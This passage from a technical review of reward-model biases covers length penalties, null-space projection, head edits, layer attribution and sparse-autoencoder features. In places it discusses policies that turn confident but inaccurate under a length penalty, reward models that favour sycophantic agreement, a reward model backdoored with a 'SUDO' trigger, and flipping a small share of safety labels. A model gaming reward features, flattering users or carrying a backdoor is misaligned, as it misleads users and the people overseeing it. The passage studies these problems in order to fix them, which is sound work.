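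- If length and confidence are uncorrelated, the average moves from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). Length falls and confidence stays the same.
- If their correlation is −0.6, because longer responses contain more hedging, the average moves from (0.7, −0.1) to (−0.3, 0.5). Length falls by the same amount, but confidence rises by 0.6.

The reward model, the correction and every result on a fixed test set are identical in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues proved a more general version of this result, in which only the starting policy varies. Depending on that policy, the same correction can improve true quality without shifting another spurious feature, improve it while shifting one, shift one without improving quality, or reduce quality without shifting one. No measurement on the test set can distinguish these four outcomes, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

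They also proved that examining the policies trained before and after the correction can distinguish the outcomes. This is less surprising because the proof relies on measuring the quantities that define the outcomes, including true quality. In practice, developers have only proxies for true quality and an incomplete list of spurious features.

The team trained Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model to see whether substitution happens in real training. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran each setting with four random seeds.

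| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the larger penalty, the policy stated slightly higher confidence in its answers but got many more of them wrong. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to those of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the change. The size of the harm is uncertain because the 95% interval for the lowest TriviaQA result runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the team tested only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset.

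It is also unclear whether the reward model gave higher rewards for confidence. Lamparth and colleagues think so, because other research has found that reward models score confident answers higher, but they didn't measure this in the trained policy's responses. The penalty may simply have removed hedging along with other words. In the example above, confidence would rise by 0.6 even if the reward gave it no weight.

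There is weaker evidence that a length penalty shifts bias from length to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The team analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could favour them. But in the training runs, the penalty did not significantly change how often the policy abandoned its answers when a user objected.

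The team also re-tested a published length correction on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. When all responses were pooled, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction left three of the five models with a stronger correlation than before, now in favour of shorter responses. The quality of the selected responses fell for two models and rose for two others. A different correction, which *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies to the final hidden state, improved the selected responses for four of the five models.

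Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Twelve reported that their corrected rewards led to better policies without lowering quality in any setting, but they didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. None of the 30 measured whether the resulting policies became more confident.

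## Removing directions from the final hidden state

Intervening inside the model can show which parts of the hidden state the head uses, whereas scores alone can't show where a bias comes from. In *One Bias After Another* (ICML 2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues deleted chosen directions from the final hidden state of five trained reward models, left the heads unchanged, and compared the scores before and after.

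### Finding a direction and projecting it out

The procedure, a form of null-space projection, has five steps:

1. Write two sets of texts that differ in one feature and in as little else as possible. For hedging, one set contains answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and the other contains the same answers stated directly.
2. Run both sets through the reward model and record each text's final hidden state.
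3. Subtract the average state of the second set from that of the first, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction p.
4. For any new text, replace h with h − α(p·h)p. With α = 1, this removes everything that h contains along p and leaves the rest unchanged.
5. Give the new vector to the old head.

To remove several directions at once, the team first made them perpendicular to one another, so as not to subtract any part twice.

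For a linear head, the new score is

r_new = r − α(w·p)(p·h)

The correction to a text's score depends on p·h, which measures how far the text's hidden state lies along p, and on w·p, the head's weight on that direction. Only p·h varies between texts. If w·p is zero, no score changes, even if p detects the feature perfectly. A change in the scores is therefore evidence that the head was using the direction. A classifier that detects length in h can't provide this evidence.

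In the earlier two-feature example, the head's weights were about 0.19 for content and 0.96 for length, and a better but shorter response lost by 0.92. Removing the length axis, p = (0, 1), changes the difference between the two responses from (0.2, −1.0) to (0.2, 0). The better response now wins, but only by 0.19 × 0.2 ≈ 0.04, because the head keeps the small content weight it learned when it relied mostly on length. In a real model, many other features could outweigh a margin this small.

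The result also depends on the choice of texts in the first step. Suppose the long texts had also been slightly better than the short ones, so that their average states differed by (0.2, 1.0). Then p would be parallel to w, and removing p would give every text the same score.

### Length

Three of the five reward models come from the developer Skywork and share a training recipe but have different backbones. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older model, from 2023, built on DeBERTa.

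For the length test, the team used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. These averaged 171 and 184 words, respectively. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. The direction p ran from the unpadded correct solutions to the padded ones.

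| Reward model | Picks the short correct solution, before → after | Picks the padded correct solution, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa is biased towards long answers. It did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% accuracy on padded solutions came from length. After the correction, it does no better than chance in either case, because the correction removes the length bias without improving the model's ability to judge solutions.

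The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and the models often score a short wrong solution above a padded correct one. Projection reduced AllenAI's gap between short and padded solutions from 25 points to about 6. The change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

### Hedging and stated confidence

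Putting a hedge in front of the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across four sets of questions. After projection, the change for each model ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

A good reward model should score a direct answer higher when the answer is right and a hedged one higher when it is wrong. Some of this pattern appeared after the correction. Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the direct version of a correct answer higher on 98.8% of the PlausibleQA questions it could answer and on 87.2% of those it got wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 74.3% and 23.1%. Removing a large general penalty for hedging had exposed a preference that depended on whether the model could answer the question. The result was less clear for Skywork-Qwen-8B, which still scored the direct version higher on 60.8% of the maths questions it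 got wrong.

The team also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which level scored highest. They then calculated the rank correlation between that level and whether the reward model had picked the right answer. A higher correlation means better calibration.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
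| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models, which had been the best calibrated. Their confidence directions apparently contained useful information as well as bias. Setting α = 1.5 reverses the sign of the component along p and halves its size, so the head penalises what it used to reward, and calibration almost disappeared in the four newer models. No single strength suits all five models, and finding the right one for each model requires questions with known answers.

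### Answer position

Reward models can also favour an answer because of where the prompt lists it. This bias was measured by placing the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn and calculating how much accuracy varied. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation across positions for DeBERTa, which favours the last option, fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points after projection. It changed much less for the newer models, which tend to favour the first option over the last. The AllenAI model's standard deviation fell from 10.8 to 7.9 points, and Skywork-Llama-8B's went from 7.6 to 7.7.

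When the prompt listed the options in a sentence, projection reduced Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy gap between first and last position from 24.3 to 19.1 points on maths. In a few cases the gap grew, for example from 3.3 to 5.5 points for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Projection is therefore at best a partial remedy for position bias in the newer models.

### Effects on other texts

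Deleting part of the hidden state could damage the reward model's other judgements. Combining the corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, only from 70.1% to 69.3%, though the accuracy of AllenAI's model fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. The statistical test allowed for a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so it rules out serious damage but not a loss that would matter when choosing between leading models.

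Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average score gap between good and bad responses from 20.2 to 5.2, with almost no change in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this gap matters for training. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but a policy trained on those scores behaves as if the penalty for moving away from its starting point had doubled.

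The length direction came from maths solutions, so the team checked whether removing it also worked on RewardBench 2's more varied texts. For DeBERTa, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For the four newer models, the correlation was already positive and rose, most of all for AllenAI, from 0.369 to 0.441. The team expected a rise, since these models had penalised length on maths and the correction removes that penalty. A positive correlation isn't necessarily a bias, because longer responses may be better. But a correction fitted on texts where a model penalises length can strengthen a positive correlation between score and length on other texts.

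The hedging direction transferred better. In 257 comparisons where the correction changed the preferred response, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response as more uncertain on average than the one it replaced (3.29 versus 2.40 out of 10).

In best-of-64 selection, the most practical check, average accuracy of the selected solutions on new GSM8K problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models averaged 69.4% both before and after. Their original scores hardly depended on length among these candidates, with correlations between −0.024 and 0.030, so there was little to correct. The strong penalty for padding in the earlier test evidently matters less among solutions written without a request for padding.

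For open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, the team estimated new length directions from the longest and shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. Selection got worse only for AllenAI's model, whose corrected choices won 46.2% of comparisons with its original choices after an adjustment for length.

### Agreement with users

To test for sycophancy, the team added a user's suggested answer to each question. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it on 24% to 63% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. The team then removed the direction that separates agreeing with the suggestion from disagreeing. The table shows the results on BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks. Useful agreement means accepting a correct suggestion on a question the model had got wrong without it.

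| Reward model | Harmful agreement, before → after | Useful agreement, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7% → 64.6% | 41.2% → 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |

Harmful agreement fell in every model, but useful agreement fell more. On the maths questions, however, the AllenAI model's harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while its useful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

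The team explains this by saying that agreement is collinear with useful signals, meaning that both move the hidden state along the same line. Suppose that agreeing with a user moves h by one unit along p, whether the user is right or wrong. The correction then subtracts α(w·p) from the agreeing answer's score in both cases, so no value of α can reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement. Separating the two would require a second direction that indicates whether the user is right. On a question the reward model can't answer, h may contain no such information, and the user's suggestion may be the best evidence available.

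### Style

The other bias the team considers resistant is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 responses, they measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to it, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text that was unusually probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

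This is weaker evidence of a bias than the padded solutions, because text to which this model assigns high probability may also be better. The team argue that a linear correction cannot work for style because the signal is entangled with content and varies between prompts, but they don't report scores after removing a style direction.

### Low- and high-complexity biases

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues call length, hedging and position low-complexity biases because a linear correction reduces them enough to be useful. They call agreement and style high-complexity. This distinction mainly describes what worked, but they also support it with a separate test, iterative null-space projection. The test trains a linear classifier to distinguish two sets of final hidden states, removes the direction the classifier used, and trains a new classifier on what remains. The table gives the range of results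 across the five reward models. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random text from one set above a random text from the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Feature | AUC at first | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Harmful or useful agreement | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
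| Style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

These results only partly support the division. The team put style and position in different classes, but the two behave much alike. A classifier detects each moderately well at first and does little better than guessing after one direction is removed. More information remains about length. After one removal, a classifier could still detect it in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B with an AUC of 0.77, yet projection had reduced that model's gap between short and padded solutions from 12 points to 3. This can happen because leftover information about a feature affects the score only if the head gives it weight.

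The agreement row differs from the others because it compares harmful agreement with useful agreement, not agreement with disagreement. Its low values mean that a linear classifier can barely distinguish the two kinds of agreement in most of the models, which is good evidence for collinearity. They don't show that agreement itself takes many directions to represent.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that resistance is about linearity. If d is the difference between the average states of the two contrast sets, then p is d divided by its length, and full removal changes the average score gap between the sets from w·d to

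w·d − (w·p)(p·d) = 0

This holds for any feature and any linear head, so on the texts used to find p, projection removes the average effect of agreement as completely as that of length. If the correction still fails, it must be because individual texts differ from the average, new texts differ from the contrast sets, or p also contained useful information.

Some of the tests are also harder to pass than others. The length correction only has to stop padding from affecting the scores, and the maths test has no cases where a longer solution should win because it explains more. The agreement correction has to preserve agreement when the user is right. The hedging correction mostly passed a similarly demanding test, so different standards don't fully explain the results. Projection seems to work when scoring doesn't require the information along p. This distinction is simpler than one based on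 complexity and fits the results better.

### Editing the head instead

With a linear head, replacing w with w − α(w·p)p gives the same scores without changing h, and it needs no extra computation when the model is in use. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removed several directions from the heads of eight reward models in this way. Each direction was estimated from pairs in which the model had preferred a flawed response to a good one of similar length and structure. The models' accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points.

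Accuracy rose in all eight models on a group of flaws that includes excessive agreement with the user and missing caveats, for example from 64.8% to 89.5% for one 3-billion-parameter model. The agreeable response is always the worse one in these pairs, so the test can't detect a loss of useful agreement, and the gain doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that sycophancy resists linear correction. The test also favours overcorrection, and the team chose α between 1.1 and 2.5 for every model, which goes beyond removing the directions and makes the head penalise them. The same caution applies to *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), which reports that adding a probe-based penalty to a reward model's score made the answers selected with it less sycophantic.

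Fein, Lamparth and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning on their corrected scores. Their closest test was best-of-64 selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did train policies in *BiasReducer*, using a related edit to the head. Their method estimates the directions in which h varies with features such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and chooses which of them to reduce for each dataset. They used two language models as policies and compared training on the original scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model with training on the edited scores.

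Training Qwen3-4B on the original scores increased its average response from 274 words to 331, compared with 285 when it was trained on the edited scores. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated response quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original scores and 4.53 with the edited ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, quality was almost identical, at 4.02 and 4.01. Sycophancy was lower with the edited scores for both policies, at 0.04 instead of 0.08 for Qwen and 0.03 instead of 0.11 for Llama. This is encouraging evidence that an edit to the head can remain effective under optimisation. It doesn't rule out bias substitution, because the judge rated only quality, verbosity and sycophancy, whereas the harm in Lamparth and colleagues' training runs appeared in factual accuracy and stated confidence.

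## Decomposing a score by layer, component and feature

Deleting a direction from the hidden state tests a feature that researchers already suspect of affecting the score. They can also split the whole score into parts and look for the largest. Each part can be the contribution of a layer, an individual attention or MLP block, or a feature that a second network learns from the hidden states.

### The score as a sum over blocks

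The residual stream is a sum, and a linear head preserves sums. In a model with L layers, the vector at the last token just before the final normalisation is

x_L = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

where x₀ is the token's starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP blocks. Without normalisation, the score would be

r = b + w·x₀ + w·a₁ + w·m₁ + … + w·a_L + w·m_L

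Each dot product is the contribution, or attribution, of one block. A 32-layer model has 64 of these, plus one for the starting vector.

The final normalisation complicates this. In Llama models, it divides x_L by its root-mean-square size, s. If w′ is w with the normalisation's learned weights folded in, the score becomes

r = b + (w′·x₀ + w′·a₁ + w′·m₁ + … + w′·m_L) / s

This is exact for a single text. But s depends on all the blocks together, so removing one block would rescale the contributions of all the others, and s generally differs between texts. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for analysing reward models, omits the division by s when projecting individual layers and blocks onto w. Nadaf reports that normalising every layer hardly changes the main results about depth.

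The earlier head, with w = (0.5, −1, 2), gave a score of 2 to the preferred response, whose final hidden state was (2, 1, 1). For this example, we ignore normalisation and assume that the backbone has a single layer. The starting vector is (1, 0, 0), the attention block adds (0, 1, 0.5), and the MLP block adds (1, 0, 0.5). They contribute 0.5, 0 and 1.5 to the score, respectively.

### Projecting earlier layers onto the reward direction

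One can also apply the head to the residual stream at an intermediate layer ℓ, which gives the projection w·x_ℓ + b. Nadaf calls this the reward lens, after the logit lens of 2020, which applies a language model's unembedding matrix to its intermediate layers. For a preference pair, the gap between the two responses' projections can be measured at every layer. Nadaf defines the crystallisation depth as the first layer at which this gap reaches half its final value, as a fraction of the network's depth.

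Nadaf applied the method to about 695 RewardBench pairs and two reward models with 32 layers each. One, from Skywork, has a single linear head. The other, ArmoRM, has 19 heads with labels such as "helpfulness" and "safety", and a small gating network that sets each head's weight based on the prompt. ArmoRM therefore has no single reward direction, so Nadaf used the average of the 19 weight vectors and ignored the gating network.

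| Type of pair | Skywork: depth (mean ± s.d.) | ArmoRM: depth (mean ± s.d.) | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 6.4 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 9.4 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 5.2 | 0.05 |

In the Skywork model, half of the gap appears only in the last few layers. Late blocks are also among the largest individual contributors. In both models, the last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category Nadaf reports. In the Skywork model, the two or three MLP blocks before it were almost as consistent.

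Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its many heads. This is possible, but the averaged direction isn't the one ArmoRM uses for any particular prompt. The final gaps are also tiny, so a small random fluctuation can push one past its halfway point early. Correctness pairs have both the smallest gap and the earliest, most variable depth, as one would expect if noise were responsible.

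### Why a late gap doesn't mean late information

The projection measures information only along w, so it can't establish that the Skywork model computes which response is better only in its last three or four layers. An earlier layer can represent quality in a completely different direction, because the training loss depends on w's alignment with the final hidden state, not with any earlier one.

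Suppose w = (0, 1) and two responses differ by (1, 0) at layer 20. The gap along w is zero. If a later block copies the first coordinate into the second, the final difference is (1, 1) and the gap is 1. With the reward lens, the preference would first appear at that later block, but a probe with weights (1, 0) could already separate the responses at layer 20. Finding when the information becomes available requires training a separate probe at each layer, as in layer sweeps on frozen models.

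### Attribution and activation swapping

A block's contribution also differs from its causal effect. In the one-layer example, the attention block contributed 0 to the score. Suppose the MLP block produces its output only because of what the attention block added. Without the attention block, the final hidden state would then be (1, 0, 0) and the score would fall from 2 to 0.5, so the attention block's causal effect is 1.5.

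Nadaf measured causal effects with activation patching. This means running the model on the preferred response, replacing one block's output with its output for the rejected response, and recording the change in the score. Nadaf did this for all 64 blocks and calculated the rank correlation between the size of each block's attribution and the size of its effect.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
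| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Attribution did not predict causal effect in either model. For the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLP blocks had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) but almost no effect when swapped. The first two MLP blocks had the largest effects (30.31 and 11.53), followed by the first attention block (6.09). For the correctness pair, attention blocks in the middle layers had the largest effects.

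The main weakness, which Nadaf acknowledges, is that each correlation comes from a single preference pair. Nadaf also suggests that late blocks have little effect because parallel paths compensate for them, but this can't apply to the last MLP block, since only the normalisation and the head come after it. Swapping that block's output at the last token should change the score roughly in line with the difference in its contributions.

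More likely, the swap never reached the last token. The library copies activations only up to the length of the shorter response. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the preferred one keeps its original activations, and a swap in the last MLP block can't affect the score. In the early layers, the same procedure mixes up the words of two different responses. The 30-point effect is several times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected responses, so it probably reflects damage to the text's representation more than the removal of a preference. Attribution and effect differ in principle, as the example shows, but these experiments provide little evidence of how much they differ in practice.

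Some of Nadaf's other results are also preliminary. In the library's bias tests, ArmoRM rewarded a confident tone and the Skywork model penalised it, but this comparison used only two pairs of texts, and no bias test used more than three. Nadaf also estimated directions for six concepts and measured their cosines with w. In the Skywork model, the cosines for confidence and hedging, which are near opposites, were both positive (0.261 and 0.245), so the estimated directions probably share some property unrelated to either concept. Adding each direction to the residual stream raised the score linearly, which Nadaf presents as causal evidence. However, all six slopes are about 2.9 times the corresponding cosine, as a linear head automatically produces when vectors of equal length are added near the end of the network, so the slopes provide almost no new information.

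### Sparse autoencoders

Even a single block's output mixes many properties of a text. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It expands a hidden state of a few thousand numbers into tens of thousands of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from those that remain. A common version is

z = TopK(E(x − c))

x ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here E is a learned matrix, c is a learned vector, and TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each feature i has a fixed direction d_i. Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction. Researchers then collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and use a language model to describe what those texts have in common.

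Applied to the final hidden state, this gives another additive decomposition:

r ≈ b + w·c + z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + z_M(w·d_M)

Feature i adds w·d_i to the score per unit of activation. The formula leaves out w·e, where e is the reconstruction error. Ordinary training keeps e small overall, but even a small error can change the score considerably if it points along w. *IR³* (2026) adds a term to the training loss that penalises error along w. Nadaf's library can calculate w·d_i, but Nadaf leaves the experiment to future work.

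In a 2024 forum post, Riggs and Brinkmann used sparse autoencoders to look for features in a preference model. Since then, researchers have built new reward models around sparse features and searched for features in existing ones.

### SARM: a head on sparse features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided the reconstruction error by placing the head directly on the feature activations. Their design, SARM, works as follows:

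1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text. It sees only the last token of each sentence, since the aim is to capture the meaning of whole sentences, not of individual words.
2. Discard all the layers above the middle one, as well as the part of the autoencoder that rebuilds the hidden state.
3. Freeze the encoder and put a linear head on the feature activations at the last token of the response.
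4. Train the head and the remaining layers on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The score is exactly z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M. With the 8-billion-parameter backbone, there are 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any text.

GPT-4o described what the features respond to after training. A feature it labelled as calculations and programming has a head weight of +0.00080, and one for ethical considerations has +0.00071. A feature for derogatory and offensive content has −0.00083, and one for harmful advice has −0.00088. The signs make sense, but the labels are imprecise. The examples for the ethics feature include a stock offer to answer further questions, and those for the offensive feature include a mild joke about sausages. One sentence about reusable code is an example for both the programming feature and a feature labelled general advice.

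Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. Changing a weight can't affect texts in which the feature is inactive, so the result mainly shows that this feature is active on the intended texts and rarely on others.

On RewardBench 2, the SARM model with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a full-size Skywork model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, and training the autoencoder on every token lowered it to 71.5, so the sparse features helped within this design. The team doesn't report results for an ordinary linear head on the same middle layer, so we can't tell whether the autoencoder improves on the standard design. Still,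 it seems possible to make a reward model more interpretable without making it less accurate.

The team also varied the layer, using a 3-billion-parameter backbone with 28 layers. The RewardBench 2 score was 36.2 with the autoencoder at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10, 62.5 at layer 14, 64.2 at layer 21 and 62.9 at layer 28, so using half of the network worked almost as well as using all of it. This contrasts with the Skywork model's crystallisation depth of 0.90, but the team trained the remaining layers for the task in each case, so the result doesn't show what the middle layers of an ordinary reward model contain.

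### SAFER: tracing features to preference data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in finished reward models. They trained two models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, and then trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states three-quarters of the way through each network. For each feature, they added up its activations over all preferred responses (A⁺) and all rejected responses (A⁻) and calculated

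s = (A⁺ − A⁻) / (A⁺ + A⁻ + C)

where C is the average of A⁺ + A⁻ across features, which prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the relevance to safety of the features with the largest positive or negative s, and the team kept the 32 that received the top rating.

The highest-ranked feature had s = 0.59, so it was more active in preferred responses. Yet GPT-4o described it as representing content that involves or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The feature may be more active in preferred responses because good refusals often name the harm they refuse to help with. Whether a feature should raise or lower the score therefore can't be inferred from its label alone.

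To test the features, the team used them to rank the training pairs by how strongly each pair favoured safe behaviour. They reversed the labels of the highest-ranked pairs, trained new reward models on the altered data, and measured accuracy on RewardBench. For comparison, they also reversed random pairs and the pairs with the largest score gaps. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 94.9% on safety and 89.1% on chat when trained on the original data.

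| Pairs reversed | Safety, 0.5% reversed | Safety, 5% reversed | Chat, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.7% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| Largest score gap | 93.2% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| Chosen with safety features | 86.9% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Reversing one pair in 200 lowered safety accuracy by 8 points. Choosing the pairs to reverse by their score gaps lowered chat accuracy more than safety accuracy, whereas choosing them by features didn't affect chat accuracy. Removing the lowest-ranked pairs raised safety accuracy, but by much less than reversing pairs lowered it. The highest safety accuracy was 96.5%, after removing 4% of the data.

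This is convincing evidence that the features identify the training pairs that matter most for safety. It is weaker evidence about how the original reward model computes its scores, because the team tested the features by retraining on different data rather than changing them inside the model. A good classifier of harmful topics, trained on another model's hidden states, might have picked out many of the same pairs.

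### Suppressing features inside a reward model

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, ran the more direct test by trying to reduce reward models' preference for Markdown formatting, such as bold type and bullet points. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. Using existing sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, they found the ten features that responded to the formatting most strongly and consistently. They then set those features to zero while six reward models scored new texts.

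The team measured the effect on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points where the wrong answer was better formatted. It fell by 5.1 points where the right answer was better formatted, and by about 1 point where both were formatted alike. Removing a bias towards formatting should produce this pattern, and the results show that the scores depended on these features.

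Most of the strongest candidates were in layers 1 to 3, and one of them responds to the asterisks that mark bold type. So a feature from the first tenth of the network can affect the final score, even though the reward lens shows the preference appearing much later. Later layers may also contain formatting features, but the team searched only layers 0 to 9 because the autoencoders came from the original language model and reconstructed the reward models' later layers badly.

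Sun and colleagues conclude that this kind of correction requires sparse features, because a simpler method reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. That method subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain hidden states from all texts at several layers, even those without Markdown. They didn't compare their method with null-space projection, which removes only as much of a direction as each text contains.

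*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used sparse features to find out why rewording can reverse a reward model's preference. GPT-4o rewrote pairs of responses, keeping their meaning, until the reward model ranked them in the wrong order. For one Skywork model, a small classifier using layer 12 activations distinguished the rewritten pairs from the originals with 50.9% accuracy on raw hidden states and 94.6% on sparse features.

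The features are computed from the raw hidden states, so they can't contain more information than those states. But the experiment averaged both over all the tokens in a response, and averaging can erase differences in the raw states that the encoder would have detected in individual tokens. The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of whatever reversed the preference.

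Suppressing the features that the rewriting had activated most strongly restored the right preference in 29.5% of the reversed pairs, but it also reversed 14.2% of the pairs that the model had originally ranked correctly. The same method worked much better on a reward model with a deliberate backdoor, where adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt reverses the preference. It restored 95.1% of those reversed pairs and reversed only 4.4% of the pairs originally ranked correctly. Sparse features seem better suited to isolating a single distinctive trigger than to isolating the diffuse effects of rewording.

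### Probing for separate preference dimensions

Researchers can also choose the dimensions in advance instead of letting an autoencoder find features. In *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), Huo, Wang and colleagues created MRMBench, which tests whether a reward model's final hidden state contains information about harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each dimension, they froze the reward model and trained a linear probe on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses.

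On the easier version, with two classes per dimension, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary chat model. The largest gain was in harmlessness, from 80.4% to 90.9%, and the other five dimensions gained between 2 and 5 points. Most of what the probes can detect is therefore present before any reward training.

Some of the scores probably overstate what the models represent. Five reward models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their probes give the same answer for every text and that 90.9% is the share of texts with the most common label.

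Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. On every dimension, the probe's accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with the policy's results. This is limited evidence that the benchmark is useful for choosing between reward models, because the ten differed only in backbone size and amount of training data. Any measure that improves with more data would have correlated with the results too.

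A probe also can't show whether the head uses the information it detects. The team tried to determine this by measuring the distance between a response's hidden state and the average states for each dimension, and they interpret a short distance as reliance on that dimension. But the calculation doesn't involve the head's weights w, so it would give the same result for any head. The distance is more useful for detecting unfamiliar text. When the team skipped policy updates for responses that were far from every average, the trained policy beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 57.3% with ordinary training and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of responses at random.

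### ArmoRM's labelled heads

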